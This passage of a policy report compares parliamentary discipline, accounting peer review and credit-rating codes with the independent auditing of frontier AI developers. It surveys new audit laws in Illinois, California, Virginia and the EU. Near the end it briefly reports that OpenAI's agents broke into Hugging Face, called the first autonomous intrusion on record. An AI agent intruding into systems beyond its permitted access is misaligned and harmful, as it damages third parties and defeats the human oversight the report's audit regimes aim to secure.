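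That power caused another crisis in 2021. The code forbade members to lobby for companies that paid them. The Commissioner found that Owen Paterson, a former minister, had repeatedly lobbied ministers and officials for two companies that paid him more than £100,000 a year. A committee of members and lay people agreed and recommended suspending him for 30 sitting days, long enough to allow his constituents to petition for a new election.

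Paterson said the investigation was unfair and that he had no proper appeal. On 3 November the government told its members to support a plan to halt the case and redesign the system, and the Commons approved it by 250 votes to 232. The opposition refused to cooperate, newspapers were scathing, and the government abandoned the plan the next day. Paterson resigned, and his party then lost his seat, which it had held comfortably for years. In 2022 the Commons gave members a right of appeal to an independent panel. The reform was reasonable, but the government had tried to change the rules in the middle of an ally's case.

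### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

A frontier developer that writes its own safety policy and judges its own compliance is in a position similar to the one Thompson describes. Its managers depend on one another, and the people reviewing a rushed launch may have approved the last one. Developers could also form a truce of their own, since a company that publicly accused a rival of skipping tests would invite the same scrutiny. Evaluators who need a developer's goodwill to be invited back are in a position like Filkin's. The Commons' solution might work for them too. A company could appoint an auditor for a term of several years that it could neither end early nor renew.

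The best argument for letting legislatures discipline themselves, however, does not apply to companies. A legislature needs some protection from the courts and the executive because part of its job is to restrain them. An AI developer has trade secrets to protect, but it has no constitutional role that would suffer if an outsider decided whether it had kept its promises.

Legislators also face voters. Elections punish misconduct unreliably, as Thompson's figures show, but the threat of losing votes made a British government reverse itself within a day. The people a dangerous model might harm can't vote out its developer's chief executive, and many aren't customers who could cancel a subscription.

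The biggest difference is who chooses the inspector. The Commons as a whole appoints the Commissioner, but no member can pick one or refuse an investigation. Paterson needed a majority of the House to vote publicly to stop his case. A developer under a purely voluntary code can choose a more agreeable auditor when the contract ends, and may never have to explain why.

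## What peer review among accountants achieved

American accounting firms could once choose their own inspectors too. From 1977 to 2002, the firms that audited companies on the US stock market also reviewed one another, under rules from their own professional body. The system included published opinions, a permanent staff and a supervisory board, which made it much more developed than today's voluntary codes for AI. It collapsed soon after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, the same month Enron's auditor passed its review.

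### How accountants reviewed one another

A financial auditor checks whether a company's published accounts follow the accounting rules. US law has required such audits of most listed companies since the 1930s, but until 2002 it largely left the profession to inspect its own auditors. Congress considered changing this in 1977, after the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt and several companies were found to have paid bribes abroad and hidden them from their auditors. Charles Bowsher told the Senate that the profession created its own system, whose supervisory board he later chaired, as an alternative to legislation.

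The AICPA, the accounting body that now helps to certify AI agents, set up a section for firms with public clients and required those firms to have a peer review every three years. A five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by the firms' dues, supervised the reviews. The section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited about 17,000 public companies, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Membership in the section was voluntary until 1988, when the AICPA began requiring it for any of its own members who audited public companies, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002) by the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

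Suppose a firm with 25 staff audited one public company, a maker of pumps. Its review worked as follows:

1. The firm hired a reviewer, usually another accounting firm. It could also use an association of firms or ask the AICPA to appoint a team. Two firms could not review each other.
2. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the notes and evidence behind each audit. They checked whether the firm had suitable rules on matters such as independence, training and the choice of clients, and whether staff followed them. They did not test the pump maker's accounts themselves.
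3. The reviewers gave an opinion on the firm as a whole.
4. A committee of accountants examined the opinion, demanded improvements if necessary and then published it. The Board's staff also looked at every review, but in 2000–2001 they read only the report and selected papers for 221 of the 368 reviews.

Most penalties were practical. Between 1978 and mid-2001, the committee ordered closer supervision of firms' internal checks 476 times. In 137 cases it made a firm hire an outside consultant, for example to check accounts before the firm signed off on them. The section could also expel a firm, and voted to do so in December 2001 after one with a very bad review failed to make the improvements it had promised. An expelled firm kept its licence, which only a state board could revoke, but its accountants could not both audit public companies and remain AICPA members.

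A separate committee looked into lawsuits over failed audits. It never met the accountants who had done the audit and only occasionally read their working papers. When the AICPA's ethics division suspected an individual of misconduct, it generally waited two or three years for the lawsuit to finish, because it had no legal power to keep its files confidential. An AI evaluator could have the same difficulty if it investigated an incident at a company facing a lawsuit, such as OpenAI, which California is now suing.

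### Did clients trust the opinions?

Critics had warned from the beginning that firms would do one another favours. If companies had believed this, they would have ignored the opinions when choosing an auditor. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) tested whether they did, using 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counting the public clients each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after it received its opinion.

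| Opinion | What the reviewers found | Number of firms | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | Serious (34 firms) or very serious (7 firms) weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

The percentages come from this formula:

change = (clients gained − clients lost) ÷ (1 + clients at the start)

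A firm with nine clients that gained one and lost two would score −1 ÷ (9 + 1), or −10%. Hilary and Lennox added 1 to the number of clients to avoid dividing by zero, since almost a third of the firms had no public clients.

About three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients, since changing auditors is expensive. But 12 of the 41 firms with bad opinions lost clients overall and only two gained any. Among firms with clean opinions, 60 grew and 29 shrank.

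Hilary and Lennox found evidence that clients were responding to the opinions rather than to problems they already knew about. The opinions were not significantly associated with client gains or losses in the year before publication. Clients also responded to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls, but not to those they could. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients that had published misleading accounts, judging by enforcement cases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. That last result is weaker evidence, because the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate.

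This is good evidence that the opinions distinguished better firms from worse ones, but it doesn't show that reviewers found most of the serious problems. It is also limited evidence about the largest firms, because the median firm in the study had 25 staff and one public client. The results barely changed when Hilary and Lennox removed the seven national firms, but seven are too few to study separately. They had already excluded Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, because its review finished as the scandal began.

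For the design of a code, Hilary and Lennox's most useful finding is that reviewers gave more favourable opinions to firms they didn't compete with, which in this study mostly meant firms more than 50 miles away. A firm that wanted an easy review could therefore hire a reviewer from another city. Reviewed firms could object in a published letter, and Hilary and Lennox found no firm that disagreed with its review, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that competitors were unfairly harsh.

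### Reviews of the largest firms

Five firms (Andersen, Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) dominated the audits of big companies and reviewed one another's work. They often found major flaws but published high marks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on an unfinished SEC report and summarised in the magazine *CFO* in January 2002. In 1999, for example, PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations of auditing standards at KPMG. The SEC thought that five of the KPMG audits should have been invalid because of conflicts of interest.

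The SEC never finished the report. CNN (2002) quoted a spokeswoman who said it "just petered out" when Harvey Pitt became the SEC's chairman. Pitt had been a lawyer for all five firms, but CNN had no specific information that he cancelled it. Because the report remained a draft, its conclusions deserve some caution, though other evidence supports them. After visiting the Public Oversight Board in February 2000, SEC staff complained about a "particularly uninformative" letter of comment, the public document that explains the weaknesses reviewers found. They also worried that the large firms were not being objective and candid with one another.

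Large firms sometimes criticised each other in public. Ernst & Young gave a modified opinion to McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm, partly because of poor checks at practices McGladrey had recently acquired. But PricewaterhouseCoopers received an unmodified opinion in the 2000–2001 round, even though the SEC had announced in January 2000 that the firm had broken independence rules more than 8,000 times. The violations varied in seriousness, so the unmodified opinion doesn't prove that the reviewer was too lenient.

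In August 2000, an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the Board as their main client, to remind them that they were working for the public. The AICPA refused because its own committee ran the programme. It agreed only to address reports to that committee as well as to the firm under review.

### The dispute over special reviews

The violations at PricewaterhouseCoopers led to a dispute over who controlled the Board. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, had asked the Board to check whether audit firms were obeying the independence rules, which limit, for example, the shares an auditor's staff may own in its clients. After the SEC's announcement in January, people suspected that the other large firms had similar problems, and the Board began to plan special reviews of the eight largest firms.

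In a letter dated 3 May 2000, the AICPA section's director told the Board that the section would not pay for the special reviews until all parties had agreed on whether to hold them and on a work plan (Brumbeloe, 2000). This gave the firms under investigation a veto. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, made the letter public a week later and called the decision a significant setback to independent oversight.

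Butler, Copeland and Grafton (2000), the heads of KPMG, Deloitte and Andersen, defended themselves in a letter to Levitt. They wrote that they had supported the Board for 23 years and did not favour any "cut-off" of its funding. They wanted financial accountability, and argued that the Board should be as independent of the SEC as of the profession. Butler had also told CFO that there was "absolutely no value" in checking several past years of investments, since KPMG was introducing a new system.

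People who pay for an investigation can reasonably ask what it will cost without having a veto over its scope. Nor could a new system show whether past audits had been independent. Turner later overstated what the firms had withheld. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Lynn Turner on Legislation That Would Eliminate the PCAOB*, he recalls them withholding all the Board's funding, but Brumbeloe's letter covered only the special reviews.

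In June 2000 the five largest firms agreed with the SEC to more limited reviews by the Board. The Board asked the firms for documents in July 2001 and still didn't have them in January 2002. Meanwhile, it spent more than a year negotiating a charter to protect its independence. The charter capped the Board's annual budget at $5.2 million, which GAO found was over 50% more than its regular spending. The Board therefore probably had enough money for routine work, but it couldn't make the firms cooperate with an investigation they didn't want.

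### Andersen's favourable review

In November 2001, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its review of Andersen, Enron announced that it would correct several years of accounts. Deloitte extended the review to other audits by the Houston office that had audited Enron, and to Andersen's policies on the kinds of transactions behind the corrections. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours supervising the work.

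Deloitte still gave Andersen an unmodified opinion, which the Board's staff supported. Andersen announced the result in early January 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review* reported that the review covered 240 audits and that Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 without reporting any problems. According to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002), the criticisms that came with the opinion concerned the documentation of some procedures, communication with clients' audit committees (the directors who oversee a company's accounts), and the written assurances Andersen obtained from clients' managers.

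The review did not include Andersen's audits of Enron, because the rules normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit and Enron's investors had already sued. Deloitte's opinion may have been accurate, since a firm can do 240 decent audits and one disastrous one. The Public Oversight Board pointed out that an unmodified opinion gives no assurance about any individual audit. But lawsuits tend to follow bad audits, so the rule excluded many of the audits that most needed review.

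Andersen also had a strong reason to keep Enron happy. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

The Board ended before Andersen did. On 17 January 2002 Pitt announced a plan for a new oversight body. The SEC had worked out the plan with the AICPA and the five largest firms without consulting the Board, which voted to disband three days after the announcement. Bowsher compared the decision to an auditor resigning from a client. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Going Concern's *#TBT*, Levitt was disappointed by the Board's "inability to put teeth in its programs". His criticism fairly describes the results, although the firms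 had done much to keep the Board weak.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, soon after another huge accounting fraud was exposed at the telephone company WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The 2007 PCAOB speech *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession* describes this as a move from oversight negotiated with the profession to oversight based on statute.

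| | Until 2002 | Under Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Other accountants, usually chosen by the firm | The PCAOB's own staff |
| Frequency | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years for others |
| Funding | Dues that the AICPA's section controlled | Fees that public companies must pay |
| Investigations | Depended on cooperation | The PCAOB can demand documents and testimony from audit firms |
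| Penalties | Corrective measures or expulsion from the section | Fines, suspension or a ban on auditing public companies |
| Other services for audit clients | Many allowed, within SEC limits | Several banned, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems |

Companies still pay their own auditors, but the Act requires independent directors on the audit committee to hire and oversee them. It also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. The Public Oversight Board had wanted companies to change audit firms every seven years, and to be allowed to dismiss a firm earlier only if the audit committee decided this was best for shareholders. That would have done much more to free auditors from the fear of losing a client.

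*Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it* (LSE Business Review, 2016) notes a common argument that the move from peer review to PCAOB inspection sacrificed expertise for independence. The PCAOB partly addresses this by hiring experienced accountants, but they can go back to the firms. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

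The PCAOB reported deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 4% of firms that received modified or adverse opinions under peer review, because the PCAOB counts individual audits and chooses many of them because they are risky. Still, it suggests that many audits have deficiencies for outside inspectors to find.

The PCAOB keeps some of its findings private. It publishes flaws in particular audits without naming the companies, and it publishes criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months. Hilary and Lennox consider this a step backwards, because peer review opinions were published once a review was complete and clients used them. When they asked the PCAOB why this had changed, they learned only that Congress had decided it. The chance to keep criticisms private does give a firm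 a reason to fix problems quickly, and American nuclear operators improved under private inspections. But those operators' insurer could read the reports, whereas a company choosing an auditor can't see the unpublished criticisms.

Legal backing hasn't made the PCAOB permanent either. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, although the final law left out that provision.

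### The code for credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had a similar but shorter history. In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of national market regulators, published a code for them. It covered the quality of ratings, conflicts of interest and openness about methods. An agency could depart from any provision if it explained why, an approach known as "comply or explain". In 2006 the European Commission decided that the code made a law unnecessary for the time being.

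The largest agencies published their own codes, which followed most of the provisions. The codes didn't prevent the lax ratings of mortgage packages that preceded the 2008 crash. Nobody had the job of rejecting a poor explanation, and an agency could comply with most of the code while using bad models.

Binding rules came in stages. A 2006 US law gave the SEC power to register and examine rating agencies, but it took effect only in 2007, after the agencies had rated many of the worst packages. In 2009 the European Union adopted mandatory registration and supervision, and banned agencies from advising the companies they rate. The United States tightened its own rules in 2010. Borrowers still choose and pay most agencies. Congress told the SEC to study a system for assigning agencies to some ratings, but the SEC never adopted one.

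AEF-1's conflict rules have a similar weakness, unless somebody who reads an evaluator's disclosures can refuse to accept the evaluation.

### What carries over to AI audits

An AI developer that pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest as Enron did. The six signatories of the White House Accord could adopt a modest remedy from Sarbanes-Oxley and let board committees of independent directors hire and dismiss auditors. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that an outsider should choose the auditors instead, especially at companies whose founders control the board.

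Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley sets a one-year period for auditors who take senior financial jobs with a client. A similar rule would have delayed any move by the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Such a rule would be a heavier burden in AI, because a specialist in AI deception has far fewer possible employers than an accountant.

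AI evaluators could start reviewing one another fairly soon. Apollo's staff, for example, could read SecureBio's records and judge whether its conclusions followed from its tests. But the AI Evaluator Forum has only about a dozen members, and banning reciprocal reviews would do little in such a small group. If Apollo reviewed SecureBio, SecureBio reviewed METR and METR reviewed Apollo, each would still have a reason to be lenient. Many evaluators also don't compete with one another because they specialise in different dangers, and in accounting, reviewers who weren't competitors of the firm under review tended to be more lenient.

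Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, along with philanthropists, investors and insurers, to fund public analysis of the quality of audits. In the 2000 dispute, the accounting firms kept paying for the Public Oversight Board's routine work and withheld money only for an investigation that threatened them. A promise of several years' regular funding would not have stopped them. To prevent a similar refusal, AI companies would also have to commit money in advance for investigations that nobody has planned yet, and give up any right to approve each one.

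Accountants had agreed standards, which most AI auditors lack, so a reviewer could compare an audit with written rules. Even so, an expert panel in 2000 thought the standards for quality control were so general that firms with weak practices could pass. AI auditors often have only a developer's own safety policy to work from, and many of these policies are even vaguer.

The law also required public companies to have audits, so a company that lost confidence in its accountants after a bad review had to hire others. A bad review could therefore send business to a better firm. If an AI evaluator received a bad review, most developers could choose not to hire any evaluator.

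## How voluntary codes are turned into law

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California, Virginia and the European Union have also started to build on voluntary rules, and the White House Accord's signatories accept that its steps might become law. Legislators have four main techniques for turning voluntary codes into law, and each fills a different gap.

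| Technique | Gap it fills | Current case | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require an audit | A developer can decline to hire an auditor | Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Register or license auditors | Anybody can sell AI audits | California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
| Recognise a private standard | Legislators lack the expertise to write one | California SB 813 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |
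| Accept adherence to a code as evidence of compliance | A broad legal duty doesn't tell developers what to do | EU Code of Practice | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

### Requiring an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but no developer has to hire an auditor under it until a year later.

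The audit duty covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The auditor checks whether they have done so.

The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of public documents, although the company may forbid note-taking and keep the papers on its premises. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and list the people who did the work and their conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe the kind of information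 it removed and why.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

The law also requires an auditor but not an outside tester. A framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum for that work. If the developer in the virus example promised outside biologists five days with each model and gave them five, the auditor would have to report that the developer had kept its promise.

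The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A fine of that size may be enough to make a large company hire an auditor, but it wouldn't stop the developer in the earlier example from breaking a promise of 20 days to save $150 million. The published report may matter more than the fine, because it makes a broken promise much more likely to become known.

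SB 315 also changes the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith. The new clause doesn't limit who may receive the information, so it might protect an engineer who told an outside tester about a violation, whereas California's SB 53 might not.

### Registering and licensing auditors

A duty to hire an auditor achieves little if a friendly consultant will do. California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, sets rules for the auditors themselves. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit that the law covers without registering with a state agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

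- They may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although reasonable pay for the audit is acceptable.
- They may not audit anything they materially helped to design, build or run.
- Nobody may seek or discuss a job with the client while working on its audit.
- Nobody may work on the audit who had a material role in its subject as the client's employee during the previous 12 months.

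These rules close some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. They would have required the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic to end the talks or leave the project. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators removed that provision, so an auditor can now apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

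AB 1405 covers only audits of controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with California law. SecureBio's pre-release model tests would probably fall outside it, and so would an audit done only to comply with Illinois law. The auditor's report must disclose gaps in access and evidence, but it goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

California has also regulated auditors before requiring many audits. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that the state had not yet enacted a law requiring independent AI audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits of large developers, but the final law does not. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

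A registry is weaker than a licence because the law doesn't require the California agency to test auditors' competence before registering them. Auditors send the agency their credentials and procedures, which it publishes, and it can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. A licensing body would check applicants before they could work. That would keep out incompetent auditors, but it could also shrink an already small supply of specialists.

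As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems, apply to a state agency for a licence (Virginia Public Access Project, *HB797*, 2026). The governor approved a much shorter version on 8 April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026). This version instead required a legislative commission to study whether a framework for such organisations was feasible and to report by 1 November.

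The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes this as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation. But under the official text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the commission has to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework, and it may decide against one.

### Recognising a private standard

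Legislators can delegate the writing of audit standards to an agency. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on the same day as AB 1405, requires the same state agency to decide by 2028 what an auditor must do to qualify as an independent verification organisation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards, including those that AI auditors have published. AEF-1 fits that description, although the agency is free to reject it.

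No company has to hire one of these organisations, but the law gives companies a reason to do so. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the virus example, the developer could show the court a good audit as evidence of reasonable care, and the injured person could still argue that the developer had ignored an obvious danger. This seems a sensible balance, because an audit that guaranteed victory in court would give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

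The July version of the bill was more ambitious and would have created a seven-member commission to write both minimum and advanced standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology well, but they have a conflict of interest because they will advise the state on who is fit to audit their employers.

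AB 1405 goes further in recognising a private code, but only for accountants. Licensed accountants who follow the AICPA's code of conduct and its other professional standards automatically satisfy the state's independence rules for AI audits. If someone complains about them, the state accountancy board investigates. Evaluators that follow AEF-1 do not automatically satisfy these rules. The law doesn't specify an edition of the AICPA's code, so the AICPA may be able to change what California accepts without a vote in the legislature.

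### Treating adherence as evidence of compliance

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about when to launch a model.

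A duty to "assess and reduce" risks can be read in many ways, so the Code explains how to meet it. Following the Code to show compliance also takes less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, as well as running their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

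The exception for comparably safe models saves scarce experts from testing minor updates. The exception for unavailable evaluators is necessary while so few are qualified, but it needs oversight because a developer that offers four days' access and a broad secrecy clause may find no suitable evaluator willing to do the work. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues think could range from black-box access, where current best practice is enough, to white-box access, where the Code calls for something more innovative.

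The European Commission's AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and some of them asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. A low score could make it harder for a developer to rely on a friendly evaluator's report. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also commission its own independent evaluations, with access to source code. A developer in Europe that refuses to hire a strict evaluator may therefore still be evaluated by one.

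The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few with sufficiently advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) noted that the company must still obey the AI Act. Meta might find it hard to prove compliance without outside tests.

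The Code gets outsiders to test the model, and the Illinois law requires an outsider to check whether the company followed its own framework. A large developer that signed the Code and is subject to the Illinois law will need both kinds of review.

### The federal proposals

Congress could replace some of the state laws before the first Illinois audit. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's analysis, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations, set rules on their conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year. Unlike the Illinois auditors, these organisations would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate as well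 as whether the company followed it. They could therefore object if the developer in the virus example promised biologists only five days.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for stronger government powers. In a June essay quoted in the same analysis, he compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government stop risky training and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could afford these rules more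 easily than a small competitor could, but that doesn't show they are unnecessary.

On 16 October, Politico published a milder bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is nearly the reverse of the rule for aircraft, where the manufacturer has to prove that a new design is safe. Proving such a risk would be especially hard for the government because the developer holds most of the evidence.

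Anthropic's bill would override some state laws. The company accepted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Obernolte has long argued for a national AI standard instead of separate state rules, so a final version of the Great American AI Act might override them too. The effect of Amodei's November plan would depend on how Congress drafted it.

Illinois has prepared for a federal law that does not override state rules. The state will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if it has designated those rules and they require audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal law that expressly overrode the Illinois law would remove that safeguard and could leave the state with a weaker audit requirement or none.

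### When to legislate

Industry groups argue that it is too early to make audits compulsory. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said there were no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors and too few resources for such complex work. These groups have an interest in delay, but others share some of their doubts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. Cliff Hayes, who sponsored Virginia's HB 797, told VPM News that many AI bills were premature and technically unsound (carried by WHRO, 2026).

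An early law could entrench a bad auditing method. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few of either. The first auditors may borrow checklists from accounting because these are familiar and easy to defend in court. Companies would then build their record-keeping around those checklists, and audit firms would have a reason to resist better methods.

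Waiting is also risky, because a voluntary code can reassure the public enough to postpone a law until something terrible happens. The accounting and rating industries both got strict laws only after their own rules had failed. Anthropic also changed its mind about waiting. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted industry, government and universities to experiment first. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here" and wanted binding rules. Evaluators had learned a good deal from voluntary experiments in those two years, but the experiments had not produced agreed standards.

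Legislators sometimes act before a disaster. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a law passed early can still take effect too late. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes a European business association that called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the first autonomous intrusion on record came days before the Commission could fine model developers.

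The stronger case is for legislating early on who must be audited and how independent the auditor must be, while leaving the test methods easy to change. California has partly done this. AB 1405 sets the independence rules in statute but refers auditors to widely recognised industry standards for their methods, and SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. Compulsory audits would also give people a reason to train as auditors and develop better methods, which they may not do while their only potential clients can refuse to hire them. Illinois has allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. That is a short time to build a profession, but frontier developers may release several generations of models in that time.
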